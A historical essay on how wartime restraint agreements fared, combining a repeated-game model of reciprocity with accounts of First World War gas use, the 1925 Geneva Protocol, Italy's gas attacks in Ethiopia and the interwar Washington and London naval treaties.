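# How mutual restraint agreements fared in major wars, from gas bans to naval arms limits

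## What restraint agreements are and how they can hold during a war

A restraint agreement is an understanding between rivals that each will give up or limit a weapon, or avoid a practice in war, as long as the other does the same. It may be a signed treaty or an unwritten, tacit arrangement. States made many such agreements as industry changed their armed forces. Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* lists treaties of 1868, 1899, 1907, 1922, 1930 and 1936, covering exploding and expanding bullets, poison gas, bombing from the air, submarines and warships.

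States have a mixed record of keeping restraint agreements in war. James Morrow, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, summarises that record in draft chapters for IILJ's *Hauser Globalization Colloquium Fall 2009* (2009), a seminar at New York University. He writes that twentieth-century states generally kept the treaties on chemical weapons and generally failed to spare civilians, while their treatment of prisoners varied from war to war. The same government often kept one rule and broke another in the same war, so a general respect or contempt for law cannot be the whole explanation.

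### Kinds of limit

A use ban forbids states to use a weapon in war but lets them make and store it. The Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of poison gas, is the standard example. A government may therefore enter a war with the weapon in stock and must keep choosing not to use it.

A capability limit restricts how much of a weapon a state may build or own in peacetime. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, capped the tonnage of the leading naval powers' battleships and aircraft carriers. Such a limit affects a war indirectly, through the forces each side starts with, and states can resume building once fighting begins.

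Rules on the treatment of people protect those who are held by the enemy or take no part in the fighting. The 1929 Geneva Convention on prisoners of war, for instance, required captors to feed, house and protect captured soldiers. Once ministers sign such a convention, camp guards and front-line infantry have to carry it out.

Some treaties combine these limits. States that join the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions agree not to possess or use these weapons. Lamberth and Scharre argue that complete bans have fared better in war than rules that permit a weapon in some circumstances, because enemies can more easily agree on what counts as a breach. They also observe that limits succeed most often when the weapon has modest military value. This weakens their argument, since states may accept a complete ban because they have little use for the weapon.

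### Enforcement between enemies

Inside a country, police and courts can enforce a contract. Two states at war have no such authority above them, and each is already using as much force against the other as it can or dares. Courts may act later, though mostly against the side that lost. Morrow's IILJ chapters open with an example. On 15 August 1945, after Emperor Hirohito had announced Japan's surrender by radio, Japanese officers at Fukuoka took seventeen captured American airmen out of the city and beheaded them. They acted under a 1942 Japanese law that made air raids on Japan a capital crime. Colonel Yoshinao Sato, who led the group, later testified that the law was meant to frighten American mothers into starting an anti-war movement. A commission convicted Sato and 24 other officers in December 1948, which was possible only because Japan had lost.

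During a war, the main sanction for breaking an agreement is the enemy's response. Reciprocity means answering compliance with compliance and violation with violation. Retaliation in kind means answering a weapon with the same weapon. A reprisal is an otherwise unlawful act meant to make an enemy stop its own violations. The killings at Fukuoka were not reprisals, because the raids had already ended. Deterrence works earlier, when a government refrains from an act because it expects to lose more than it would gain. The law of 1942 was an attempt at deterrence, but it failed, and American bombers burned 22 per cent of Fukuoka's buildings in June 1945.

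The role of reciprocity in the law of war has changed. Britain, France and the Soviet Union joined the Geneva Protocol on the condition that it would no longer bind them if an enemy broke it. The Geneva Conventions of 1949 require states to protect prisoners and other victims of war "in all circumstances" and forbid reprisals against them. Bryan Peeler, a political scientist at the University of Manitoba, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Why Reciprocity Refuses to Die* (2025) that governments nevertheless still think in terms of exchange. He borrows Robert Keohane's distinction between specific reciprocity, which is an immediate trade, such as the prisoner exchanges between Russia and Ukraine, and diffuse reciprocity, which is the expectation that good conduct will earn a return over time, perhaps from somebody other than the enemy.

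That wider return is one reason neutral opinion matters to a state at war. The state may need loans, supplies or allies, and it can lose all of them by committing an atrocity. Peeler's sequel, the Lieber Institute's *Reciprocity Without Retaliation* (2026), gives the example of John McCain, the American politician and former prisoner of war, who wanted the United States to apply the Geneva rules even to terrorists who ignored them. He was concerned about the country's moral standing and its later claims on behalf of its own captured soldiers.

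A violation can also hurt the side that commits it. Gas can drift back over that side's own trenches, and troops who must cross contaminated ground need masks and lose time. Habit restrains armies too, since they are slow to use weapons they have never trained with or that their officers despise. This idea is central to Jeffrey Legro's theory of organisational culture. None of these restraints helps much unless a government controls its own troops.

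### A repeated game

Game theory can show when the threat of retaliation is enough to maintain restraint. Suppose two enemies decide in each period of a war, such as a month, whether to use a forbidden weapon. In each pair of invented payoffs below, the first number is for side A and the second is for side B. Higher is better.

| | B holds back | B uses the weapon |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
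| **A uses the weapon** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A single period is a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by using the weapon whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if B uses the weapon too. The same is true of B, so both use the weapon and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both held back.

Repetition changes the calculation. Let δ be the chance that the contest continues for another period. As *Repeated Games* shows, the expected number of periods is then 1/(1 − δ). Suppose also that both sides follow what *Reputation and Repeated Games* calls the grim strategy: each holds back until somebody violates, and after that both use the weapon for good. A side that keeps the agreement can expect

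3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

A side that breaks it gets 4 once and 1 in every later period:

4 + δ + δ² + … = 4 + δ/(1 − δ).

Restraint holds if the first sum is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 4(1 − δ) + δ, or 3 ≥ 4 − 3δ, so δ ≥ 1/3. For example, restraint is worth 6 and violation 5 at δ = 1/2, but at δ = 1/5 restraint is worth 3.75 and violation 4.25, so the agreement fails. The threshold is low because the violator gains only 1, once, and then loses 2 in every later period.

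A high δ makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it. If each side expects the other to use the weapon in every period, each does best to use it too, however long the war may last. Morrow argues in his IILJ chapters that treaties have practical value because two states that publicly ratify the same text tell each other which of the possible patterns they mean to follow and which acts would end it.

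If the victim cannot reply, the violator gets 4 in every period, or 4/(1 − δ) in all. This exceeds 3/(1 − δ) for every value of δ, so the agreement fails however long the war is expected to last. A slow reply weakens the agreement less. If the victim needs one extra period to bring its own weapons into action, the violator gets 4 twice before the payoffs fall to 1, and the condition becomes δ² ≥ 1/3, or δ of at least about 0.58. With two extra periods, it is δ³ ≥ 1/3, or δ of at least about 0.69. A stockpile can therefore help a ban on use to hold, even if the state that keeps it never means to use it first.

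Restraint also weakens as defeat approaches. If one side puts the chance of still fighting next period at only 1/4, restraint is worth 4 to it and violation about 4.33, so it violates. An enemy who foresees this would get 0 in the current period by holding back and 1 by using the weapon, so it uses the weapon too. If both sides knew which period would be the last, the agreement would fail from the start. Neither would hold back in the last period, so neither would have anything to lose by violating in the one before, and so on back to the first. *Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* works through this backward induction. Real wars seldom have a known last period, and what happens after the war can also matter. If a government facing defeat expects that a violation would bring trials or a harsher peace, and that these would lower its payoff by at least 1 in the table's units, it has reason to hold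 back even in the final period, though a leader who does not expect to survive the defeat has no such reason.

The main weakness of this simple game is that it treats every period alike. Morrow (2009), in *Modeling Minutia*, models a war as a series of battles that move the front towards one side's victory or the other's. In his model, a violation raises the chance of winning a battle but also harms the violator. If it adds ten percentage points to that chance and the harm equals 5 per cent of the war's stakes, it is worthwhile only where winning the battle instead of losing it is worth more than half of those stakes. The difference between winning and losing a battle grows as a side nears victory, since one more success may end the war, and a beaten enemy cannot retaliate. So when the first violation comes late, Morrow expects it from the side that is winning. The two models disagree because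 they make different assumptions about what a violation achieves. In the repeated game, a desperate side takes one last gain, whereas in Morrow's model a single battle can do little for a side that would need to win many more.

Soldiers may have played a game of this sort in the First World War. The political scientist Axelrod, in *Excerpts from The Evolution of Cooperation*, uses the sociologist Tony Ashworth's research to describe the "live and let live" system on the Western Front. Battalions that faced each other for long periods in quiet sectors shot to miss, shelled at fixed hours and left each other's ration parties alone. They also showed that they could do worse. German snipers, for example, fired at cottage walls until they had cut a hole in them. The artillery had less interest in keeping the peace because it had less to fear from retaliation, and the infantry courted its forward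 observers and asked them not to start trouble.

A critic writing for Good Authority, a political science site, thinks Axelrod misapplied the prisoner's dilemma to the trenches, as Joanne Gowa argued in a 1986 review. The objection depends largely on whether a battalion gained anything by shooting first. Axelrod assumes it did, because a weakened enemy would be less dangerous if a major battle came. But if firing mainly drew return fire, holding back was the better choice even for a single day, and we don't need a repeated game to explain the quiet.

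### Orders from above and acts of individuals

So far this section has treated each side as a single decision-maker, but some violations require an order from the top, while individual soldiers can commit others on their own. Infantrymen cannot use gas unless their commanders issue it, but any of them can shoot a man who is trying to surrender. Ships and aircraft fall in between, because a submarine captain or a pilot can break the rules without asking but a private cannot. Morrow finds in *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* that average compliance across types of rule follows the same order.

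Even a few acts by individuals can undermine restraint, because the enemy often cannot tell them from policy. Suppose that in each period there is a chance e that the victim mistakes a stray act for a deliberate breach and ends restraint for good. If the act does little harm, the condition in the game becomes δ(1 − e) ≥ 1/3. When e is one in ten, neither side has a motive to cheat in a long war, but a mistake will end restraint after ten periods on average.

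A milder reply reduces that danger but may convince the other side that it need not discipline its men. According to Axelrod, soldiers in the trenches commonly answered an unacceptable act with two or three shots for one, and the exchange usually died down afterwards. In the Pacific in the Second World War, by contrast, some Japanese soldiers pretended to surrender to draw Americans into the open, and Americans responded by ignoring white flags and taking no prisoners. Even a soldier who did not want revenge had reason to fire, because the next white flag might also be a trap.

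Governments can police their own armies, but they have to investigate violations, and every soldier they lock up is one fewer at the front. In Morrow's model of military discipline, a government either watches closely enough to deter all violations or does not watch at all, depending on how burdensome watching is. Real armies are less absolute, since their courts-martial catch some offenders and miss others. Control from above can also destroy restraint. British, French and German headquarters all wanted to end the trench truces, but failed for as long as they could not see who was aiming to miss. They succeeded once they ordered raids on enemy trenches, because prisoners or casualties proved that a raid had taken place.

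### Non-use and compliance

When two enemies sign a ban and neither uses the weapon, the ban may not be the reason. In some cases in Morrow's state-level model, neither side would gain from a violation even if its enemy could not respond, so restraint needs no agreement. In the IILJ chapters, he counts a belligerent as compliant on gas if specialist histories report no use by it, and he acknowledges that he cannot tell from his data how often fear of retaliation, rather than self-restraint, kept both sides within the rules.

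When a state did not use a weapon, there are usually at least five possible explanations, and each should leave different evidence. The state may have lacked the capability, in which case its records will show empty depots or too few shells, masks and trained crews. It may have had the weapon but seen no military advantage in it, perhaps because the wind was unreliable or ordinary explosives worked better. If it feared retaliation, its leaders should have discussed what the enemy could do in return, and they should have been less restrained against enemies who could not retaliate. Law is a more likely explanation if legal advice stopped a plan that the generals favoured and the enemy could not have punished. Culture is more likely if officers neglected a promising weapon before anyone raised law or retaliation.

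These explanations can overlap. An army that dislikes gas will buy little of it, and a few years later its restraint will seem to come from a lack of capability. Leaders may also misjudge their enemy, so their beliefs about its stockpile matter more than the stockpile's actual contents. A treaty can contribute to restraint that seems to rest on fear alone, if it persuaded both sides beforehand that using gas would provoke retaliation in kind.

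## Gas bans from the Hague Declaration to the war in Ethiopia, 1899–1936

States broke the first modern ban on poison gas within sixteen years of signing it in 1899. They agreed to a broader ban in 1925, which Italy broke ten years later. Germany in 1915 and Italy in 1935 both used gas on people who had no masks and no gas of their own. Germany's enemies acquired both within months, but Ethiopia never did, so the two wars took very different courses.

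### The Hague rules

The signatories of the *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases* (text published by the International Committee of the Red Cross) promised on 29 July 1899 not to fire "projectiles the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases". This wording did not cover gas released by other means, and arguably did not cover shells that also scattered metal fragments, since spreading gas was not their sole object. The promise applied only in wars between the parties, and it lapsed if a state that had not joined entered such a war on either side. The United States never joined. On a literal reading, the Declaration therefore stopped binding anyone when the United States entered the First World War in April 1917, though by then all the main armies had long been using gas.

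The Hague regulations on land warfare contained a broader rule. The 1907 version forbade armies "to employ poison or poisoned weapons", whatever the means of delivery. In *The Moral Status of Chemical Weapons*, a chapter published by the US National Defense University, Mattox notes that the 1899 conference had adopted the same prohibition and had also banned weapons calculated to cause unnecessary suffering. He adds that hardly anyone disputed that the gases of the First World War were poison.

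### From tear gas to chlorine

The escalation to lethal gas began with irritants. Soon after the First World War started, French soldiers were using hand grenades and rifle cartridges filled with ethyl bromoacetate, a tear gas that the Paris police already used. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute gives this account in the first volume of its study of chemical and biological warfare (SIPRI, 1971), and notes that French and German writers argued for much of the 1920s over which country had started it.

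British officers also asked about stink bombs for clearing dug-outs, and chemists at Imperial College in London offered the army another irritant in the winter of 1914. The army thought the irritant was too mild to break the Hague rules, but turned it down because using it might lead the Germans to do the same.

On 27 October 1914, German artillery fired 3,000 shrapnel shells containing an irritant at Neuve-Chapelle, but the French apparently noticed nothing unusual. On 31 January 1915, it fired 18,000 tear-gas shells at the Russians at Bolimow, but the weather was too cold for the liquid to evaporate properly. German officers concluded that irritants had to be used in large quantities. SIPRI thinks that once they were used to planning on this scale, they were probably bound to consider more lethal chemicals eventually.

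Trench warfare made using gas more attractive. Erich von Falkenhayn, the chief of the German General Staff, later wrote that ordinary weapons had often failed completely against trenches. Germany had also used up most of its pre-war explosives, and the British blockade cut off the Chilean nitrates it needed to make more. Because shells were scarce, the chemist Fritz Haber proposed releasing chlorine, which attacks the lungs, from cylinders in the front trenches and letting the wind carry it to the enemy.

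German troops first released chlorine from cylinders on 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium. Over the whole series of attacks there, they released 498 tons from 20,730 cylinders. British medical posts counted more than 7,000 gas casualties in April and May, including more than 350 deaths, but this count omits many men who died in the field and probably the Canadians. General Foulkes, who commanded Britain's chemical troops, estimated 10,000 casualties and 3,000 deaths. Both figures cover only the forces under British command, not the French.

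The German command had refused local commanders' requests for extra reserves and ammunition, and its troops could not fully exploit the gap that the gas opened. SIPRI concludes that the command regarded the attack as a trial and did not expect a major success. If so, Germany gave up a legal restraint and the advantage of surprise for an experiment. SIPRI also doubts that German leaders took the risk in the belief that the Allies could not retaliate, because chlorine is one of the simplest industrial chemicals to make and Allied factories already produced some.

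Germany's legal defence was that it had released the gas from cylinders rather than firing it in projectiles. This fit the wording of the Declaration but did not address the rule against poison, and it became irrelevant in July 1916, when German guns began firing lethal gas shells in quantity on the Somme. Each side also argued that the rules no longer bound it because the other had used gas first. To make this argument, Germany had to treat French tear gas as equivalent to a gas that destroyed men's lungs.

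### Retaliation, phosgene and mustard gas

The Allies decided in early May 1915 to retaliate with gas. Lieutenant General Sir Charles Ferguson, a British corps commander, called gas a cowardly form of warfare but argued that Britain could not win by refusing to copy it. Anger also threatened other restraints. After a gas attack at Ypres, Company Sergeant Major Ernest Shepard wrote in his diary that his regiment would now take no prisoners.

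Britain responded with gas five months later, at Loos in September 1915, when its troops released chlorine from cylinders. By Falkenhayn's account, they took the foremost German positions along 12 kilometres of front on the first day. Many German soldiers had respirators but little training, and the gas reached them before they could put the respirators on. Some of the gas blew back and injured about 2,500 British soldiers, ten of them fatally. British field commanders disliked the weapon because it filled their trenches with dangerous equipment and made the timing of an assault depend on the weather forecast.

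Better masks soon reduced the effect of chlorine, so both sides looked for higher concentrations and more poisonous gases. From December 1915 German troops mixed chlorine with phosgene, another gas that attacks the lungs. In July 1917 they introduced mustard gas, an oily liquid that contaminates the ground for days and blisters the eyes, lungs and skin. A mask does not protect the skin. British medical records reproduced by SIPRI show how the casualties changed with the gas used.

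| German weapon | Period | British casualties | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine and phosgene from cylinders | December 1915 – August 1916 | 4,207 | 1,013 | 24% |
| Diphosgene shells | July 1916 – July 1917 | over 8,806 | over 532 | 6% |
| Diphosgene shells | July 1917 – end of war | about 18,134 | 1,859 | 10% |
| Mustard gas shells | July 1917 – end of war | over 124,702 | 2,308 | 1.85% |

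The totals for the whole war are much less certain. Colonel Prentiss of the US Chemical Warfare Service estimated in 1937 that the belligerents had used about 113,000 tons of chemical agents, causing about 1.3 million casualties and more than 91,000 deaths. SIPRI calls his casualty figures very rough and considers only the British and American statistics reasonably adequate. About 56,000 of the deaths in his estimate, some 60 per cent, were Russian, and Russia had no reliable records.

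According to the British figures, which are firmer, gas caused 7.6 per cent of the army's battle casualties in France over the whole war and 15 per cent in 1918. About 3 per cent of the recorded gas casualties died, compared with roughly 27 per cent of all battle casualties. Defenders of gas cited such figures to argue that it was humane. Mattox objects that a low death rate does not settle whether a weapon is humane, because it ignores how much its victims suffer.

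Gas was most useful when it supported other weapons. Before the British attack at Messines in June 1917, gas shells helped silence the German guns, since a cloud could disable a gun crew without a direct hit. In March 1918 the Germans fired half a million gas shells in the twelve days before their Somme offensive and two million more during it. They used short-lived gases on the positions they meant to capture and mustard gas on the flanks to keep reinforcements away. The British official historians nevertheless wrote that gas "achieved but local success, nothing decisive". SIPRI finds this too dismissive because gas changed the outcome of several engagements. It agrees, however, that gas won neither a major battle nor the war.

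Most soldiers concluded that gas would remain a weapon of war. By July 1918 half the shells in a typical German divisional dump contained it, and after the war the victors kept their research establishments. The Treaty of Versailles forbade Germany to make, import or possess gas, but placed no such limit on the Allies. Winston Churchill wrote in 1919 that he did not understand the "squeamishness" about gas and was strongly in favour of using it against "uncivilised tribes", though he added that the gases need not be the deadliest.

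### The Geneva Protocol of 1925

Military advisers saw little point in a new ban. In 1920 a commission of officers told the League of Nations that gas was no crueller than some other common weapons, at least when used only against soldiers, and that limits on peacetime production would not prevent its use in war. Zanders (2026), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, traces how public opinion still kept the subject under discussion. At the Washington naval conference of 1921–1922, experts from the great powers again called restrictions impractical, but the American delegation insisted on a complete ban on use. The other powers agreed and put the ban in a treaty that also regulated submarines. France refused to ratify the treaty because it objected to the submarine clauses, so the gas ban never came into force.

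The next attempt began in May 1925 at a League conference on the arms trade, where the American delegate Theodore Burton suggested banning the export of poison gas. Delegates could not find a reliable way to distinguish gas for war from chemicals for industry. Smaller states also saw that an export ban would leave gas in the hands of countries with large chemical industries and deny others the means to retaliate. General Alberto de Marinis of Italy argued that a ban on trade made little sense without a ban on use, which mattered far more. The conference eventually dropped the trade clause and reused the Washington text. At Poland's request, it extended the ban to bacteriological warfare.

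The result, ICRC's *Protocol for the Prohibition of the Use of Asphyxiating, Poisonous or Other* (1925), closes the gap that Germany had used at Ypres by covering "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases" and all similar liquids, materials or devices, however an army delivers them. But it bans only their use, and it provides for no inspectors, no procedure for investigating complaints and no penalty.

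The parties agreed "to be bound as between themselves", and many governments spelled out in reservations what they took this to mean. Typically, a state accepted the Protocol only towards other parties and would stop observing it towards any enemy whose forces, or whose allies' forces, broke it. In practice this was a promise of no first use between parties. Zanders argues that the Protocol's wording already made it a contract of this kind, so the reservations only emphasised the point. Because the reservations covered allies, one country's violation in a coalition war could also deprive its partners of protection.

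The gas bans did not protect the inhabitants of colonies, rebel movements or states that had not joined. Spanish aircraft reportedly dropped mustard gas on Rif fighters in Morocco in the spring of 1925, shortly before or during the Geneva conference.

Most of the major powers ratified the Geneva Protocol before the Second World War, but *Primary Documents* lists the United States and Japan as exceptions. The United States, which had proposed the gas ban at both conferences, did not ratify the Protocol until 1975. Japan was not a party to it when its army used gas in China from 1937, and the Protocol did not bind either country toward the other when they went to war in 1941.

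### Mustard gas in Ethiopia

Italy invaded Ethiopia in October 1935. Both states had accepted the Protocol, so it forbade them to use gas against each other. In December Italian aircraft dropped tear-gas grenades on Ethiopian troops in the Takkaze valley, near the border with the Italian colony of Eritrea, and by the end of the month they were dropping mustard gas bombs. One type of bomb held about 20 kilograms of the liquid and contaminated only the ground within 10 or 20 metres, and Ethiopian soldiers learned to keep away from the fragments.

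The Italians then fitted spray tanks to their aircraft. Emperor Haile Selassie said that from the end of January 1936, groups of nine, fifteen or eighteen planes flew one behind another so that the spray formed a continuous sheet. People could not easily escape it or see which ground was dangerous afterwards. The Ethiopians had no protective clothing or effective defences against aircraft.

SIPRI's *CB Disarmament Negotiations, 1920-1970* (1971), another volume of the same study, summarises statements by doctors who treated the injured. Dr John Melly, head of the British Red Cross ambulance, reported about 150 severe mustard gas burns in three days near Alamata and another 200 to 300 cases in March near Lake Ashangi. Many of the patients at Alamata were women and children. So many people at Lake Ashangi were temporarily blind that his staff had to open a clinic closer to them. Aircraft sprayed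 the town of Korem on four successive days in early April.

The total quantity of chemical agents used in Ethiopia is uncertain. Soviet writers estimated it at about 700 tons and attributed 15,000 of the Ethiopian army's roughly 50,000 casualties to these agents. Haile Selassie spoke of tens of thousands of victims. Neither claim is based on a count that outsiders could check.

Some witnesses denied that Italy had used gas. Armand Frère, a Belgian lieutenant who had advised an Ethiopian army on the southern front, said he had been present at seventy or eighty bombardments and never seen a gas victim. The Italian Red Cross pointed out that Ethiopia had complained of gas attacks on Makale on dates when Italian troops already held the town. This is a good reason to distrust parts of Ethiopia's list of gas attacks, but it does not explain the burns that doctors from several countries treated.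 Two of these doctors, Norwegians at Irga Alem, also in the south, saw about twenty patients after a single raid in March. In its later legal argument, Italy came close to admitting that it had used gas.

Italian pilots sprayed the gas on the ground beside advancing columns to prevent ambushes, dropped it on Korem to disrupt a centre of communications, and used it against retreating troops so that they could not regroup. The Italians do not seem to have used gas out of desperation. The memoirs of their commander, Pietro Badoglio, suggest that his forces in the Takkaze valley could have coped without it, and SIPRI sees the first bombs there as an experiment. One estimate is that gas shortened the war by nine months or more. SIPRI agrees that it probably shortened the war but thinks that Italy would have won anyway unless other powers had taken much stronger action.

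### Reprisal, the League and sanctions

The Italian government first denied the reports. On 30 April 1936, a few days before its troops entered Addis Ababa, it told the League that the Protocol did not take away the general right of reprisal. It accused Ethiopian forces of torturing and beheading prisoners, killing civilians and using expanding bullets, and claimed the right to answer with gas "in punishment of such abominable atrocities". It also denied that any organ of the League could interpret the Protocol.

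The argument relied on the fact that the Protocol does not mention reprisals. But if any serious violation of the laws of war could justify gas, governments would hardly have needed reservations that released them when an enemy broke the Protocol itself. Italy's conduct did not look much like a reprisal either. A government that wants to make an enemy stop has reason to announce its reprisal and say what would end it, but Italy began by denying that it had used gas. The gas victims in Dr Melly's clinics included peasants and children, who had no control over how Ethiopian soldiers treated prisoners.

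The League's Council responded in April with a resolution that stressed the Protocol's importance and recalled that it bound both countries, but did not state that Italy had broken it. The International Committee of the Red Cross was cautious too. When the Ethiopian Red Cross asked for large quantities of gas masks, the Committee refused to make a general appeal and said it could request masks only for medical staff and their patients.

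League members had already begun to impose sanctions, starting with an arms embargo proposed on 11 October 1935, about two months before the first well-supported reports of gas. These sanctions were for the invasion, and members added no separate penalty for gas. The League's Covenant called for an immediate end to all trade with an aggressor, but members chose narrower measures. They did not cut off oil, which Italy needed for its aircraft and lorries, and Britain never closed the Suez Canal to Italian ships. Britain and France hoped to keep Italy on their side against Germany. Some writers think that sanctions encouraged the use of gas by making Italy anxious to win before the summer rains. SIPRI doubts this, because the Italians expanded their use of gas gradually as they met stiff resistance.

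Ethiopia's defeat showed other governments that a party to the Protocol could use gas against an enemy that had none and keep its gains, but not what would happen if both sides had gas and aircraft. In the League Council debate, one delegate warned that people in the crowded cities of Western Europe would ask what any treaty was worth if states could tear this one up. In the Spanish Civil War, which began in July 1936, the belligerents accused each other of using or importing gas, mostly on weak evidence. Left- and right-wing organisations across Europe appealed for gas masks.

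## The Washington and London naval treaties, 1922–1939

Five states agreed to limit their navies in the Washington treaty of February 1922, three years before the Geneva Protocol. That treaty and the London treaties that followed it were capability limits. They held, with some cheating, until Japan left at the end of 1936, almost three years before the war in Europe and almost five before the war in the Pacific.

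### The Washington bargain

After the First World War, Britain, the United States and Japan all had plans for more battleships than they wanted to pay for. The navy was the largest item in both the Japanese and the American budgets (Fanning, *Peace and Disarmament*, 1995). President Warren Harding also needed a political success. The historian Roger Dingman, in an article for the U.S. Naval Institute, writes that Harding told his secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, to talk sweetly to the other powers at first. If they refused to agree, the message would be "God damn you, it's a race!" Hughes opened the Washington conference on 12 November 1921 by naming the ships that each navy should scrap.

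The treaty limited the total tonnage of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and of aircraft carriers. The treaty text in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922) gives these ceilings in tons of 2,240 pounds.

| Power | Capital ships | Aircraft carriers | Capital ships as a share of the US total |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 | 100% |
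| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 | 100% |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 | 60% |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 | 33% |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 | 33% |

The first three figures for capital ships give the ratio of 5:5:3. The treaty allowed the United States and Britain over a third less than the 820,000 tons each that American naval experts had wanted. The ceilings applied to the fleets that the powers would have once they had replaced their old ships. At first, each power kept the ships listed by name in the treaty. *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (UK Treaty Series, 1924) lists 580,450 tons for the British Empire, 500,650 for the United States and 301,320 for Japan. These three powers had to dispose of all their other capital ships, including those still under construction. They had six months to make these ships useless for war, for example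 by removing the guns, ammunition and side armour, and eighteen months to finish scrapping them.

The Washington treaty limited new capital ships to a standard displacement of 35,000 tons, which is the weight of a ship ready for sea but without fuel or reserve boiler water, and their guns to a calibre of 16 inches. It also barred the powers from beginning any capital ship until November 1931, apart from two British ships and some French and Italian replacements. The London treaty of 1930 extended this building holiday to the end of 1936.

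Japan had asked for a higher ratio but accepted 60 per cent after its chief delegate, Admiral Tomosaburo Kato, obtained a ban on new bases in much of the Pacific. Under Article XIX, the United States could not build new fortifications or enlarge its naval facilities in the Philippines, Guam or the Aleutians, though Hawaii was exempt. Japan accepted the same rule for Formosa, the Kuriles and several other island groups, and Britain for Hong Kong and its islands east of 110 degrees east. Singapore lies west of that line, so Britain could build a major base there. Japan also kept the new battleship *Mutsu*, which Hughes had wanted to scrap.

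### Sixty or seventy per cent

Japanese planners expected to fight an American fleet that had crossed the Pacific. According to Zimm, in *American Calculations of Battleline Strength, 1941-2*, some of them assumed that an attacking fleet needed to be at least 50 per cent stronger than the defender. Under this rule, Japan needed more than two-thirds of American strength to deny the Americans that advantage. If Japan had 70 per cent, the American fleet would be about 43 per cent stronger (10/7), but if Japan had 60 per cent, it would be about 67 per cent stronger (10/6).

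American officers used a different rule and came to similar conclusions. They assumed that a fleet lost 10 per cent of its effectiveness for every 1,000 nautical miles from its main base, because of wear, fouled hulls, enemy attacks and falling morale. In the western Pacific it would lose about 30 per cent, so ten American units would fight like seven. They would only equal a Japanese fleet of seven, but would have an advantage of about 17 per cent over a fleet of six. The Americans considered even the larger margin barely adequate, and their war games showed that a direct advance to the Philippines could end in disaster.

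The ban on bases mattered because it kept the American fleet's journey long. If the United States had built a main base in the Philippines or Guam, 1,000 miles from the battle, its fleet would have lost only 10 per cent of its strength by the American rule. It would then have met Japan's at nine to six, the 50 per cent advantage that Japanese planners feared. This calculation combines two rough rules from different navies, but it explains why Kato could treat the ban as compensation for a lower ratio.

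The disputed ten per cent of 525,000 tons was only 52,500 tons, or one and a half battleships of the largest permitted size. Yet no ratio could satisfy both navies, because the Americans thought 60 per cent was about as much as they could safely concede, while the Japanese rule required at least 67. Civilian ministers had to overrule some of their own admirals to reach agreement. Vice Admiral Kanji Kato, a naval adviser in the Japanese delegation, reportedly swore that "war with America starts today!" when Japan accepted 60 per cent.

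The Japanese navy tried to make up the difference with harder training, better ships and an attrition strategy. NavWeaps, a website on naval weapons, describes the plan in three stages. Submarines and surface raiders would first wear down the approaching Americans. Fast battleships, heavy cruisers and large destroyers would then attack at night, and the main battle fleet would finish the fight at dawn. Most of the ships needed for the first two stages belonged to classes the Washington treaty did not cap.

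### Competition in cruisers and smaller ships

The Washington treaty let a power build any number of cruisers, as long as none exceeded 10,000 tons or carried guns above 8 inches. The major navies soon built ships to the maximum size. Pen & Sword's *Warships After London* describes this competition in "treaty cruisers" and long-range submarines, and notes that France and Japan particularly used it to compensate for having fewer battleships. The United States and Japan also converted large hulls into aircraft carriers instead of scrapping them, which the treaty explicitly allowed.

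A conference at Geneva in 1927 ended without a treaty to extend the ratios to smaller ships. Britain wanted to keep 70 cruisers to protect its sea routes, while the United States wanted parity and larger ships. The American admiral Hilary Jones threatened Japan with an arms race backed by "unlimited wealth". No head of government had staked much on the outcome.

The Depression made savings more urgent, and in April 1930 the three largest naval powers agreed in London to the ceilings listed below, as given in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*. France and Italy signed other parts of the treaty but did not accept these ceilings.

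| Class | United States | British Commonwealth | Japan | Japan as a share of the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | 60.2% |
| Other cruisers | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70.0% |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70.3% |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |
| Total | 526,200 | 541,700 | 367,050 | 69.75% |

Japan's total tonnage fell short of 70 per cent of the American total by about 1,300 tons, roughly the weight of one destroyer. Its share of heavy cruisers, which both navies considered essential in battle, was much lower. The negotiators softened this limit by delaying the last three American heavy cruisers. The United States would have fifteen by 1935, totalling 150,000 tons, so Japan would have about 72 per cent of the American heavy cruiser tonnage that year. Its share would then fall as the United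 States completed the rest.

The Washington treaty had counted only carriers above 10,000 tons, and Japan had begun a smaller one, the *Ryujo*. The 1930 treaty closed this loophole by counting carriers of any size, but it created another by exempting surface warships of 600 tons or less. Japan responded by putting heavy guns and torpedo tubes on very small hulls. One of these overloaded boats, the *Tomozuru*, capsized in a storm in March 1934. Other navies had less reason to exploit the exemption because they relied less on torpedo attacks to offset a shortage of battleships.

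### Exchanging data and hiding tonnage

None of the treaties provided for inspectors. The Washington treaty required each government to tell the others when it authorised a replacement capital ship or carrier and when it laid the keel, and to report the ship's standard displacement, length, beam and draught. The 1930 treaty required similar notices for cruisers, destroyers and submarines within a month of laying down and completing each vessel. Naval officers posted to embassies as attachés could compare these reports with what they saw in ports and shipyards.

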